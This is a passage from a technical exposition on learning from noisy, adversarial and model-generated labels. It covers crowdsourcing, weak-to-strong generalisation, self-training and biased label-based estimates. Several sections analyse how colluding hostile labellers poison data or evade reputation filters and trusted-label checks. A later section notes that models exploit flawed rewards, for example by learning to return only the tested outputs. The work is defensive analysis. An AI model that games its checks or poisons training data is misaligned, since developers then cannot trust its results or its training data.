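This argument assumes that the filter gives a fixed answer for each kind of e-mail. Kearns and Li write that their results also hold for filters that toss coins, but the example above contradicts this. A filter that tosses a coin for every invoice and job offer gets 5% of spam and 5% of ordinary mail wrong, whichever rule is true, so it meets the 10% target. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that randomised answers halve the lowest error anyone can guarantee, which is β/(1 − β) with fixed answers. The tolerable share for ε = 0.1 is then 16.7%, which agrees with the formula 2ε/(1 + 2ε) in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning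 Theory* (2025).

### Who chooses the items

In annotation, the user usually chooses the items, so a hostile labeller controls only the labels. The harm then depends on whether hostile labellers can choose which items to mislabel.

Suppose a tenth of all e-mails are invoices, and hostile labellers control 5% of the labels. If they use their whole share on invoices, they can reverse half of the invoice labels. The user then sees as many invoices marked "spam" as "ordinary", and a filter that gives all invoices the same answer may be wrong on every invoice, which is 10% of all mail. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed in 2002 that the best guaranteed error with fixed answers is 2β, where β is the share of labels that hostile labellers control, so 10% is the worst case for the best such filter. Blanc proves that randomised answers lower the guaranteed error to β.

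If the user assigns the e-mails at random, hostile labellers receive only about 5% of the invoices, and the honest labels on the rest outnumber theirs. According to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), malicious labels on randomly selected examples are no harder to learn from than random errors. The table shows the lowest error a learner can guarantee with unlimited data when the hostile share is 5%.

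| What hostile labellers control | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on randomly assigned items | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Both item and label, in a random 5% of examples | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Labels on the items they choose | 10% | 5% |

Random assignment therefore takes little effort and is a strong defence against a hostile minority, but it isn't enough against a hostile majority, who would outvote the honest labellers on every kind of e-mail.

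### A list of answers instead of one

Suppose 1,000 people rate films, and only 400 are honest. Another 400 could agree on a random reordering of the films and rate each film as an honest person would rate the one that takes its place. The two groups are then equally large and consistent. Nothing in the ratings shows which group is honest, so no method can guarantee a single correct answer. This generalises the label swap from one reversal to many possible rearrangements.

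The user may still be able to narrow the answer to a few candidates. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies data in which a share h comes from an honest source and the rest may be anything, including data chosen by an adversary who has seen the honest share. Its method returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning.

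Hostile data that resembles the honest data can shift the answer only slightly. If it differs a lot, it forms a separate group, which the user can treat as another candidate. The list of candidates is short because a group must contain at least a share h of the data to be mistaken for the honest one, so there can be only about 1/h such groups. For example, the list has about three candidates if 30% of the data is honest, and one is enough if at least 51% is honest.

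Charikar and colleagues prove this for estimating averages, among other problems. We can apply it to labels by treating each labeller's set of answers as one data point. If honest labellers make independent errors and each has an 80% chance of being right on every item, their average answers reveal the true labels. The bound on the distance between the best candidate and the honest average does not grow with the number of items, so on a large dataset the best candidate is wrong on only a small share of items. But the result requires at least 1/h times as many labellers as items, and every labeller must label every item.

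The method is less useful for learning a classification rule directly from mixed examples. Charikar and colleagues find that their general bound is essentially vacuous in a standard case, because a model that gives every item even odds satisfies it.

A user who also has some trusted data can pick the right candidate from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning, and expect the number of trusted examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They also point out that untrusted data cannot reduce the need for trusted data if the user assumes nothing about the untrusted data. De Wynter's claim holds for a user who makes no such assumption. But assuming that at least 30% of the labellers are honest is enough to make the untrusted labels useful, and this is a much weaker assumption than trusting any particular labeller.

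### Ratings from a mostly hostile crowd

It is unrealistic to expect every worker to label every item, so *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a requester who gives each worker a random selection to rate. There are as many workers as items. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, and the requester wants to find the best fraction t of them, such as the best quarter.

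At least a share h of the workers are reliable, meaning their ratings match the requester's on average and their errors are independent. The others can collude, and they know how the reliable workers behave. The requester doesn't know which workers are reliable, but can rate a few random items. These ratings may also contain random errors, provided they are right on average.

With a probability of at least 99%, the requester can find a set of the right size whose average quality is within ε of the best possible. The ratings this takes are proportional to

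- 1/(t h³ ε⁴) from each worker;
- ln(1/(h t ε))/(t ε²) from the requester.

The amount of work required from each worker and from the requester does not grow with the size of the dataset. If the share of honest workers halves, each worker has to do eight times as much work, but the requester has to do only slightly more.

The theorem does not specify the constants. If we set them to 1, a requester who wants the best quarter to within 0.2, from a crowd that is 40% reliable, needs to rate about 390 items, and each worker needs to rate about 39,000, which is more than any crowd worker would do. Steinhardt and colleagues say the requester's number is close to the minimum but the workers' probably isn't. They suggest a formula they hope is achievable, which would give about 90 ratings per worker in this example.

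Their algorithm estimates which items each worker would have put in the top share after seeing all of them. It cannot compare workers in pairs, as the three-labeller formula does, because two workers with small random selections will rarely have rated the same item. Reliable workers would have chosen nearly the same items, so the algorithm looks for estimates that make many workers' lists alike. At most 1/h separate groups can be as large as the reliable one, and the algorithm uses the requester's ratings to choose among them.

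Every worker's list has the same length. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest worker who gave them to only a tenth. The requester rates last, so hostile workers cannot adjust their answers to the check. In a more general version of the theorem, reliable workers may be harsher or more lenient than the requester, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order.

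How small can the honest share be? Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, find an exact threshold for yes/no labels when the number of workers is unlimited. If each worker labels r random items and honest workers have an error rate of η, the user can recover nearly all the labels from a fixed number of trusted ones if

h > 1/(2 − 2η)^r.

If each worker labels two items and honest workers are always right, the threshold is one quarter. If exactly a quarter of the workers are honest, the others can divide themselves equally among the three wrong pairs of answers. All four pairs then appear equally often whatever the truth is, so the labels contain no information. If slightly more than a quarter are honest, the correct pair always appears in more than a quarter of the reports. At least one wrong pair must then appear in less than a quarter, so the user can rule it out.

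Ruling out one pair of answers for every two items leaves only a few very different candidate labellings. For example, if the reports show that all the items have the same label, then the labels are either all yes or all no, and one trusted label is enough to decide which.

With ten items per worker, the threshold is 1 in 1,024 if honest workers are always right, and about 1 in 110 if they are right 80% of the time. These thresholds are possible in principle, but the proof needs roughly nʳ workers for n items, where r is the number of items each worker labels, so 1,000 items with ten per worker would need about 10³⁰ workers.

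### Filtering by reputation

Crowdsourcing platforms often try to remove bad workers without trusted labels. *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman) penalises workers for disagreement. In one version, each label on a disputed item carries a penalty of 1 divided by the number of workers who gave that label. If four workers answer yes and one answers no, the four get 0.25 each and the fifth gets 1. The user averages each worker's penalties and removes the workers with the highest averages.

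This works if enough workers are honest. Suppose half of the items are truly yes, and the dishonest workers answer yes to everything. If honest workers are right 80% of the time on average, a perfect worker gets a lower penalty than a dishonest one only if more than 62.5% of the crowd is honest. Steinhardt and colleagues' method works without such a majority, but it requires the requester's own ratings.

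A small minority of colluding workers can do serious damage. Suppose 100 workers are honest and always right, and 10 are hostile. If the only honest labels on 60 of the items come from the same ten people, each hostile worker can label the same items as a different one of those ten and reverse every label. Each of the 60 items then has as many yes labels as no labels. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that any method that uses only the labels will get at least half of such items wrong in the worst case. The attack requires hostile workers to choose their items, so random assignment would make it much harder.

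Jagabathula and colleagues tested their filters on five public datasets. With a second version of the penalty, which spreads the blame more evenly, average accuracy improved by 2.5% for majority voting and by 3% for EM. These figures are optimistic because they report the best result from removing up to ten workers, and a user without true labels would not know how many to remove. In simulations with workers who were always wrong and labelled many items, filtering made EM less accurate because it removed labels that EM could have reversed and used.

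These tests also provide little evidence about collusion. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) has the same limitation, because its simulated "adversarial annotators" don't imitate an honest group. It replaces their labels with random ones, or flips them on yes/no tasks.

Trusted labels make a filter much harder to evade. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) describes a method that uses them only when the crowd's vote is too close. Suppose 40% of a large crowd is honest and each honest worker is wrong 10% of the time. At most 64% of the crowd can then be wrong about an item, made up of the 60% who are hostile and a tenth of the honest workers. If more than 64% agree, their answer must be right. Otherwise, the user obtains a trusted label and removes everyone who disagrees with it.

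If all the hostile workers give the wrong answer to such an item, one trusted label is enough to remove them. They can stay only by labelling correctly, which does no harm. But each check also removes a tenth of the honest workers, so the method fails if honest workers make too many mistakes.

### How many trusted labels are enough?

Suppose the user has narrowed the possibilities to ten complete labellings of a dataset. One is correct, and each of the others is wrong on at least 20% of the items. The user gets trusted labels for k random items and discards every labelling that conflicts with any of them.

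A wrong candidate matches each trusted label with a probability of at most 0.8, so it survives all k with a probability of at most 0.8ᵏ. There are nine wrong candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is at most

9 × 0.8ᵏ.

For k = 24 this is 4.3%, so 24 trusted labels leave only the correct candidate at least 95% of the time. The number of labels needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, and depends only slightly on the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, 45 labels are enough. Trusted labels can therefore determine a million other labels, but only because the user already has a short list that includes the correct labelling.

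A user can do even better by choosing which items get trusted labels. If two surviving candidates disagree about an item, a trusted label for that item eliminates at least one of them. Nine labels chosen this way are always enough to eliminate all nine wrong candidates, provided the trusted labels are perfect and one candidate is entirely correct.

**Errors in the trusted labels.** According to *Minority Reports* (2025), even well-known benchmark datasets have errors on up to 10% of their items. If a random 10% of the trusted labels are wrong, the correct candidate matches all of a set of 24 only 8% of the time, so the user will usually discard it. It matches all nine of the chosen labels 39% of the time.

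The user should instead keep the candidate that disagrees with the fewest trusted labels. Only items on which two candidates differ help to choose between them, and the trusted label matches the correct candidate on nine out of ten of those items. A standard bound shows that 63 randomly chosen trusted labels are enough for 95% confidence. This rule is also better when no candidate is perfect, which is usual with a list from a real crowd.

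Errors that aren't random can be much worse. Suppose invoices are 20% of the mail, one wrong candidate marks them all as spam, and the expert who supplies the trusted labels makes the same mistake on 60% of invoices. The expert is right on 88% of all e-mails but agrees with the wrong candidate more often than with the correct one. With enough labels, the user will therefore keep the wrong candidate.

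**Trusted labels from easy items only.** Experts may prefer to label items with obvious answers, and users may prefer to keep only the items on which experts agree. Suppose half of the items are easy, and each wrong candidate is wrong on 2% of the easy items and 38% of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is 20%, but it matches all 24 trusted labels on easy items 62% of the time. The user would need 258 labels on easy items to get the same guarantee as 24 labels on random items. If the candidates differ only on hard items, labels on easy items can't distinguish them.

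If hostile labellers can guess which items the user will check, they can label those correctly and lie about the rest. The user should therefore draw the trusted sample at random from the whole dataset, after all the labellers have submitted their answers.

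## Training on labels that a model produced

Developers who need a million labels often get them from a language model and then use them to train a student model, which is sometimes the labeller itself. Either way, the labeller's information about the labelling rule f comes from its own training, so the data-processing inequality limits how much information about f its labels can provide.

### The inequality applied to a model's labels

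Let D be everything that shaped the labeller, including its training text, any human labels or feedback, and the instructions in its prompt. Let M be the trained model and L the labels it gives. If M came only from D and chance, and the unlabelled items reveal nothing about f by themselves, then

I(f; L) ≤ I(f; M) ≤ I(f; D).

The row of seven apples has eight equally likely dividing points. A model that has learned only the correct label for the middle apple has 1 bit of information about the dividing point. If it labels all seven apples a thousand times, varying its guesses where it has to guess, all those labels together still carry at most 1 bit about the dividing point.

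Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the same reasoning to a model trained repeatedly on its own output. Each version learns only from the previous version's output, so its information about the task cannot rise. In their own ongoing work, they trained a judge to decide whether answers met criteria that it had to infer from the conversation, then used its verdicts to train its next version. The judge accepted a smaller share of the same answers in every round, until it rejected nearly all of them.

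Li and colleagues call this kind of collapse the predicted outcome of a closed loop. But the inequality alone doesn't imply collapse, because a loop that loses no information also satisfies it. It also limits information rather than accuracy, so a model in a closed loop can become more accurate by making better use of the information it already has.

### What the student may lack

The inequality compares the labels with the labeller's training data, which the student may never have seen. If D′ is the student's own data, the labels can give the student up to I(f; L | D′) bits of information about f. This may be a lot when a small model learns from a large one, but it is zero when a model learns from an exact copy of itself.

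A student that has all the data may still lack the computing power to use it. Shannon's measure ignores this, as the earlier example of the 300-digit number illustrates. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes it into account. Let 𝒱 be the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. The observer's uncertainty about Y after seeing X, written H_𝒱(Y | X), is the lowest average value of −log₂ g(Y | X) that any predictor g in 𝒱 achieves. The usable information is then

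I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose two switches control a lamp, which is on when exactly one of them is up, and each switch is up half the time. Together the switches determine whether the lamp is on, so they carry 1 bit about it. But an observer who sees only one switch has no usable information about the lamp, because it is on half the time whichever way that switch points. If someone else looks at both switches and writes "on" or "off" on a tag, the tag gives the observer 1 bit, even though it adds no information in Shannon's sense to what the two switches already carry.

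Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext and the plain text carry the same Shannon information about any label, but someone who cannot break the code can use only the plain text. Computation can therefore increase usable information, even though, by the data-processing inequality, it cannot increase Shannon information. *Restoring Task-Relevant Information in Synthetic Data* reports a small test in which shuffling the pixels of pictures made them much harder for an image classifier to learn from. A second network that partly restored the pictures also restored much of the classifier's performance. If the shuffle is the same for every picture, it destroys no Shannon information.

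*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from a dataset. Among all programs that run within a time limit, it selects the one that minimizes the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining bits are what still looks random to the learner. The area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity, and it is large if the model keeps improving for a long time.

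Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of black or white cells, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | What happened in training | Structure (epiplexity) | Apparent randomness |
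|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted the last row well | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Low | As high as possible |
| 54 | The model improved slowly and steadily | High | Medium |

Someone who knows the rule and has unlimited computing power learns nothing from these last rows, since each follows from the first. But a model with limited computing power can learn a great deal from rule 54. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task. A later paper, *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), finds that higher epiplexity does predict better results on other tasks. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses epiplexity to argue that a model that writes its own exercises needs them to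 be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

None of this helps with a rule that the labeller's data contains no information about. Xu and colleagues prove that if X and Y are independent, X contains no usable information about Y. For example, if a company rejects invoices according to an internal memo that no model has read, no amount of computation on public text will recover the memo.

### How a student can beat its labeller

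Angluin and Laird's customs official could learn a rule that was more accurate than the searches it was learned from. A student trained on a model's labels can likewise become more accurate than those labels, provided the model's errors look random to the student.

Suppose all invoices from strangers are spam, but the labeller marks 20% of them as ordinary mail. If those errors are random, a student model that learns one answer for all these invoices will learn "spam" and classify them all correctly. If the labeller instead mislabels exactly the invoices written in Dutch, a student that can recognise Dutch may learn the mistake, while one that can't will still average the errors out, because it can't distinguish them from random ones.

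Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur turned this idea into a theorem in 2024, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Predictions are numbers, such as the probability that an e-mail is spam, and the error is the average squared distance from the truth. The student picks the predictor closest to the labeller's answers from a set that meets two conditions:

- the true rule f is in the set;
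- the set is convex, which means that if two predictors are in it, so is every weighted average of them.

Then

error of student ≤ error of labeller − disagreement between student and labeller,

where the disagreement is also an average squared distance.

The proof is geometric. Predictors are points, and the student s is the point in the set closest to the labeller w. The straight line from s to f lies inside the set. If the angle at s between w and f were less than 90°, a small step from s towards f would lead to a point closer to w, so s would not be the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90°, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance from w to f is at least the squared distance from w to s plus the squared distance from s to f.

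In the invoice example, a student that gives every invoice the same number will choose 0.8. The labeller's error is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, so the student's error is at most 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04. Its actual error is (1 − 0.8)², which is also 0.04. If the student then labels everything above 0.5 as spam, it makes no mistakes. A student that can recognise Dutch and copies the labeller perfectly has zero disagreement and the same error as the labeller, 0.2.

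A user can measure the disagreement without any true labels, but the theorem guarantees an improvement only if f is in the student's set. If the labeller was right and Dutch invoices really are ordinary mail, a student that cannot recognise Dutch still chooses 0.8 and still disagrees by 0.16, but the labeller's error is now zero and the student's is 0.16. The labels and the student are identical in the two cases, so the user can tell which case applies only from prior information about f.

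The term "weak-to-strong generalisation" comes from experiments that Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, used it to label new items, and trained a much larger model on those labels. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Reaching that level required an extra term in the loss that let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. The gains were smaller when the model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

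GPT-4's advantage over its labeller must have come from its own earlier training. The labels mostly had to show which of the rules it could already apply the user wanted, and that takes little information. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely rules takes about 10 bits. A labeller with a random error rate of 30% supplies 0.12 bits per label, so about 84 labels could be enough in principle, and a few thousand give a wide margin. A student that has to learn the rule from scratch needs far more labels.

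### Models that label for themselves

If a student already has most of the information, it may not need another labeller. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tests this. In the version for large datasets, a pretrained model first labels every item, and the algorithm repairs any labels that contradict each other. It then splits the items into groups. For each group, it trains the model on the labels of all the other groups, uses that model to relabel the group, and repairs contradictions again. It then merges the new labels, trains the model on all of them, and starts another round. The aim is a set of labels in which each one is easy to predict from the rest.

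*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched fine-tuning on true labels. It attributes their success to coherence, which is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the model's answers taken together. It also notes that the whole process, including pretraining, is only partly unsupervised. People wrote the pretraining text, and much of it distinguishes true claims from false ones. The method therefore brings out a rule already in the model. It could not do this for the company with the internal memo, because labels following another sensible rule for invoices would be just as coherent.

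Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, provide a good test of where such gains come from. They found that base language models could improve when fine-tuned on text that a model had generated without a prompt. Models gained most from their own text. Text from a stronger model with different training was less useful than text from a related model, and text from an unrelated family was much less useful. If the gains had come from new knowledge, text from a stronger model should have worked best. They conclude that the training amplifies what the student already knows. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise reports that a few examples can bring out strong reasoning that is latent in a pretrained model.

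**Majority vote as a reward.** *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question many times. The most common answer becomes the label, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose there are 100 questions. On 60 of them, the model's most common answer is right, and the model gives it in half of its attempts. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one in a fifth of its attempts. If training continues until the model always gives its most common answer, the results are as follows.

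| Questions | Accuracy of one attempt before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with a correct majority | 50% | 100% |
| 40 with a wrong majority | 20% | 0% |
| All 100 | 38% | 60% |

Accuracy rises by 22 percentage points even though the labels came entirely from the model's own answers. A user could have reached the same 60% accuracy without training by taking a vote among the model's answers to each question. Training also removes the model's occasional right answers to the 40 hard questions.

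*TTRL* reports better results than this calculation allows. Its trained models can be more accurate than the original model's majority vote, and they come close to models trained on the true answers to the same questions. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately can't explain this, so what the model learns on some questions must carry over to others. If correct majorities mostly come from one sound method and wrong majorities come from many unrelated mistakes, training will strengthen the method, which may then change the majority on some hard questions. The same averaging lets a student become more accurate than its labeller, but it adds no outside information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a majority-vote reward carries no more information about the correct reward than the answers that produced it.

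The method fails when wrong majorities have a common cause. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and so gains votes in each round. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) adds that voting can amplify noise when the majority is narrow. It proposes rewarding an answer only when the consensus meets strict conditions, and otherwise using the votes to rule answers out. Later work has recorded more failures and collapses, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacked a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

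### Gains from random rewards

Models have improved when trained on rewards that carry no information about the right answer. Shao and co-authors ran the best-known experiments in 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, reports that rewards for correct answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Shao and co-authors also rewarded answers that matched a label known to be wrong, which raised accuracy by about 24 points.

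Training therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards without any information about correctness. Random rewards should have had no effect on average, because they encourage good and bad answers equally often. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations.

- Training software usually clips each update, limiting how far it can change the probability of an answer. Clipping may favour what the model already tends to do, and Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of computer code happens to suit these problems.
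- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- The bias from clipping may be too small to matter, and the gains may depend on how strong the model is to begin with. Some models outside the Qwen family have gained too.

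*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used strings of random tokens as prompts, so neither the questions nor the rewards contained anything to learn. Accuracy after 500 training steps still differed sharply depending on whether the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the tokens. An instruction can prompt a useful habit, which random updates sometimes strengthen.

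Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition, as one would expect if the gains came from the model and not from the reward. Researchers still dispute the explanation, but under all the proposed explanations, the model learned nothing from the reward about which answers were right.

A rise in accuracy after training on model-generated labels is weak evidence that the labels were informative, because training on random labels can also raise accuracy. A developer can get better evidence by training a second copy of the student model on random labels and comparing the two. The results for *TTRL* and for unsupervised elicitation are most convincing on models and benchmarks where random labels do not help.

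### Model labels compared with human labels

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of label directly. It paired paragraphs from international accounting standards with passages from companies' financial statements. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled 20,000 pairs as "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable". Labelling 1,000 pairs with all three models cost at least $3. The models agreed on 11,161 pairs, and accounting analysts labelled nearly all of the rest.

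The students were two versions of a small language model that searches for passages relevant to a given standard. Akasukpe and colleagues trained each version once on 4,930 pairs that all three models had labelled relevant, and once on 1,616 relevant pairs from the analysts. They tested the students on 192 requirements that had appeared in the training data and 25 that had not. The table gives the share of requirements for which the student's top results included a relevant passage.

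| Student | Labels | Familiar requirements, top 5 | New requirements, top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSDAE version | 1,616 human | 6.2% | 36% |
| TSDAE version | 4,930 model | 4.7% | 40% |
| SimCSE version | 1,616 human | 7.8% | 32% |
| SimCSE version | 4,930 model | 5.7% | 48% |

The confidence intervals for human and model labels overlap in every comparison, and Akasukpe and colleagues conclude that unanimous model labels are a practical alternative to expert ones. But the test used only 25 new requirements, and the largest difference in the table is 12 requirements against 8. A test this small would miss quite large differences in either direction.

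The two sets of labels also differed in number and probably in difficulty. The model labels were three times as numerous and covered pairs on which the models agreed, which were probably easier. The human labels all came from pairs on which the models disagreed, and when analysts labelled the same pairs, they agreed with each other only 65.8% of the time. Nobody checked the unanimous labels, and models can be unanimously wrong, as Kohli's nine judges sometimes were. The study therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that cheap model labels on easy items can be about as useful for this student as a third as many expert labels on hard ones. The small student had far less training than the three large models, so it could learn a lot from their labels even if those labels added no information the large models lacked.

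Human labels were much more useful for pairs on which the models disagreed. GPT-4.1 labelled 95.5% of those pairs "not complied", and a majority vote of the three models was 64.1% accurate. A classifier trained on the analysts' labels to choose which model to trust for each kind of text was 82.4% accurate.

Model labels can also correct human ones. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (Hasan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used essays by crowd workers who had read a distressing news story and rated their own empathy. A language model scored each essay on the same scale, and its score replaced the worker's rating when the two were far apart. A small model trained on the mixture predicted ratings significantly better than one trained on the workers' ratings alone, and its predictions correlated with the test ratings at 0.648. The test set contained only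 the workers' own ratings, so the model's scores had helped to predict what people said about themselves, which suggests that each of the two unreliable sources contained information that the other lacked.

### Where a model's labels fail

An average accuracy can hide groups of items on which most labels are wrong. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo assign research papers to one of four subject areas. The model correctly labelled 64.7% of the database papers in one collection. When they divided those papers into clusters with similar content, its accuracy ranged from 81.0% in one cluster to 21.6% in another, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

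A student that can tell the clusters apart will copy these errors.

Thapaliya and colleagues look for such clusters without true labels. They check how often a paper's label matches the labels of papers it is linked to or resembles, and they trust the labels less where matches are rare. They acknowledge that the method works only if errors on neighbouring papers are partly independent, because a cluster whose labels all share the same mistake looks reliable. Their complete system did better than earlier ones in most tests, but the local reliability estimates added only about half a percentage point to its accuracy.

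They repeated the tests with labels from the newer GPT-5.4 mini. They tried two designs for the student, a network that used the links between documents as well as their text.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the model's labels | Accuracy of the two students |
|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 65.4% | 72.4% and 71.9% |
| Cora | 66.6% | 75.6% and 76.1% |
| PubMed | 86.1% | 80.3% and 81.8% |
| WikiCS | 74.3% | 75.5% and 73.9% |
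| DBLP | 76.9% | 77.3% and 77.7% |

On CiteSeer and Cora, both students clearly beat their labeller. The links probably helped, because papers tend to cite others on the same subject and the labeller saw only the text. On PubMed, both students did worse than their labeller. Comparing the two columns is somewhat unfair to the students, however, because the model labelled only a small selection of typical documents, on which language models tend to do best, while the students had to classify everything.

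### Checks from outside the model

A loop can gain information if something outside it affects which labels survive. Let S be the result of an outside check, such as running a program. Li and colleagues show that a model M′ trained with the help of S satisfies

I(f; M′) ≤ I(f; D) + I(f; S | D).

The last term is the information the check adds beyond the training data. If there is no check, or it adds nothing, the original limit applies.

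A reliable checker can recover right answers that a majority vote discards. On the 40 hard questions from the majority-vote example, the model is right in a fifth of its attempts, so ten independent attempts include at least one right answer 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The checker therefore finds a right answer to about 36 of the 40 questions, and the developer can train the model on the answers that passed. Random sampling produces varied answers, but the information comes from the checker, which adds up to 0.72 bits for each answer that has a 20% chance of being right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses tools as checkers to overrule popular wrong answers.

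Li and colleagues treat program runs, proof checkers and real environments as outside signals, but these add information in different senses. A laboratory experiment can add new information in Shannon's sense by revealing a fact that nobody could have worked out from existing data, such as whether a new compound dissolves in water. A proof checker gives no new information to an observer with unlimited computing power, because whether a proof is valid follows from the axioms. It does give usable information to a model that could not have been sure by itself. Running a program is similar, except that the tests the program has to pass may also contain information about what the user wants.

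Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a game-playing program, as an example of how much a model can gain from usable information. It trained without any human games, learning from the results of games against itself, and the rules alone determine who wins. Everything it learned about chess was therefore already implicit in a short set of rules, but it became better than any human player.

A check can miss errors that it doesn't test for. A proof checker confirms that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what the user intended. If a program's tests contain only three cases, a model may learn to return those three results. Li and colleagues argue that models tend to learn whichever part of a signal is easiest to learn, so they will tend to exploit a flaw if that is easier to learn than the task. However, *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted exploiting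 a faulty reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

Many tasks have no compiler or proof checker, so developers use another language model as the judge. Li and colleagues count a judge as an outside signal if it stays fixed while the student changes. Fixing the judge prevents the drift that ruined their own, but its verdicts are still model-generated labels, so the same limit applies. A frozen copy of the student, for example, starts with no information that the student lacks. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) warns that when one family of models both proposes answers and judges them, rising scores may reflect growing agreement rather than growing competence. A native speaker provides the outside check for questions such as whether an answer in West Frisian sounds natural.

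## Measuring with model-generated labels where the truth is scarce

A student model can average out its labeller's random errors and become more accurate than the labels it learned from. But when the labels are used to estimate a percentage, the estimate will be biased if the labeller makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. More labels make the estimate more precise but don't correct the bias.

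### How a biased labeller shifts an average

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers contain a mistake, and the true share is 20%. A language model labels the answers. It marks 90% of the faulty answers as faulty, but also 15% of the sound ones. The share it marks is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30.

The labeller classifies 86% of the answers correctly, but the company's estimate of its chatbot's error rate is 1.5 times the true rate.

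| Number of model labels | 95% interval for the share of faulty answers |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% to 32.8% |
| 10,000 | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 29.9% to 30.1% |

None of these intervals contains the true value. Trusted labels on 16 randomly chosen answers would give an estimate with a standard error of ten percentage points, which is as large as the error in the estimate from a million model labels.

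The same labels could be excellent for training. If each kind of answer is either entirely faulty or entirely sound, and the labeller's errors are random within each kind, a student model can average out the errors. The company could then count the student's labels instead and get 20%, but it would need trusted labels to check whether each kind is entirely faulty or entirely sound.

If p is the true share of faulty answers, the bias is

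(1 − p) × (false-positive rate) − p × (false-negative rate).

Here the bias is 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.10, or ten percentage points. It depends on p as well as on the labeller. With the same error rates, the bias is zero if 60% of the answers are faulty, and the labeller understates the share by 7.5 points if 90% are faulty. A labeller that gave the right total on one dataset can therefore give a wrong one on the next.

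Comparing two groups doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. Suppose two chatbots are both wrong 20% of the time, but the labeller marks 15% of the first chatbot's correct answers as wrong and only 10% of the second's, perhaps because it prefers the second's style. The company will see error rates of 30% and 26%. With 10,000 answers from each chatbot, that gap is more than six standard errors, even though the chatbots are equally accurate.

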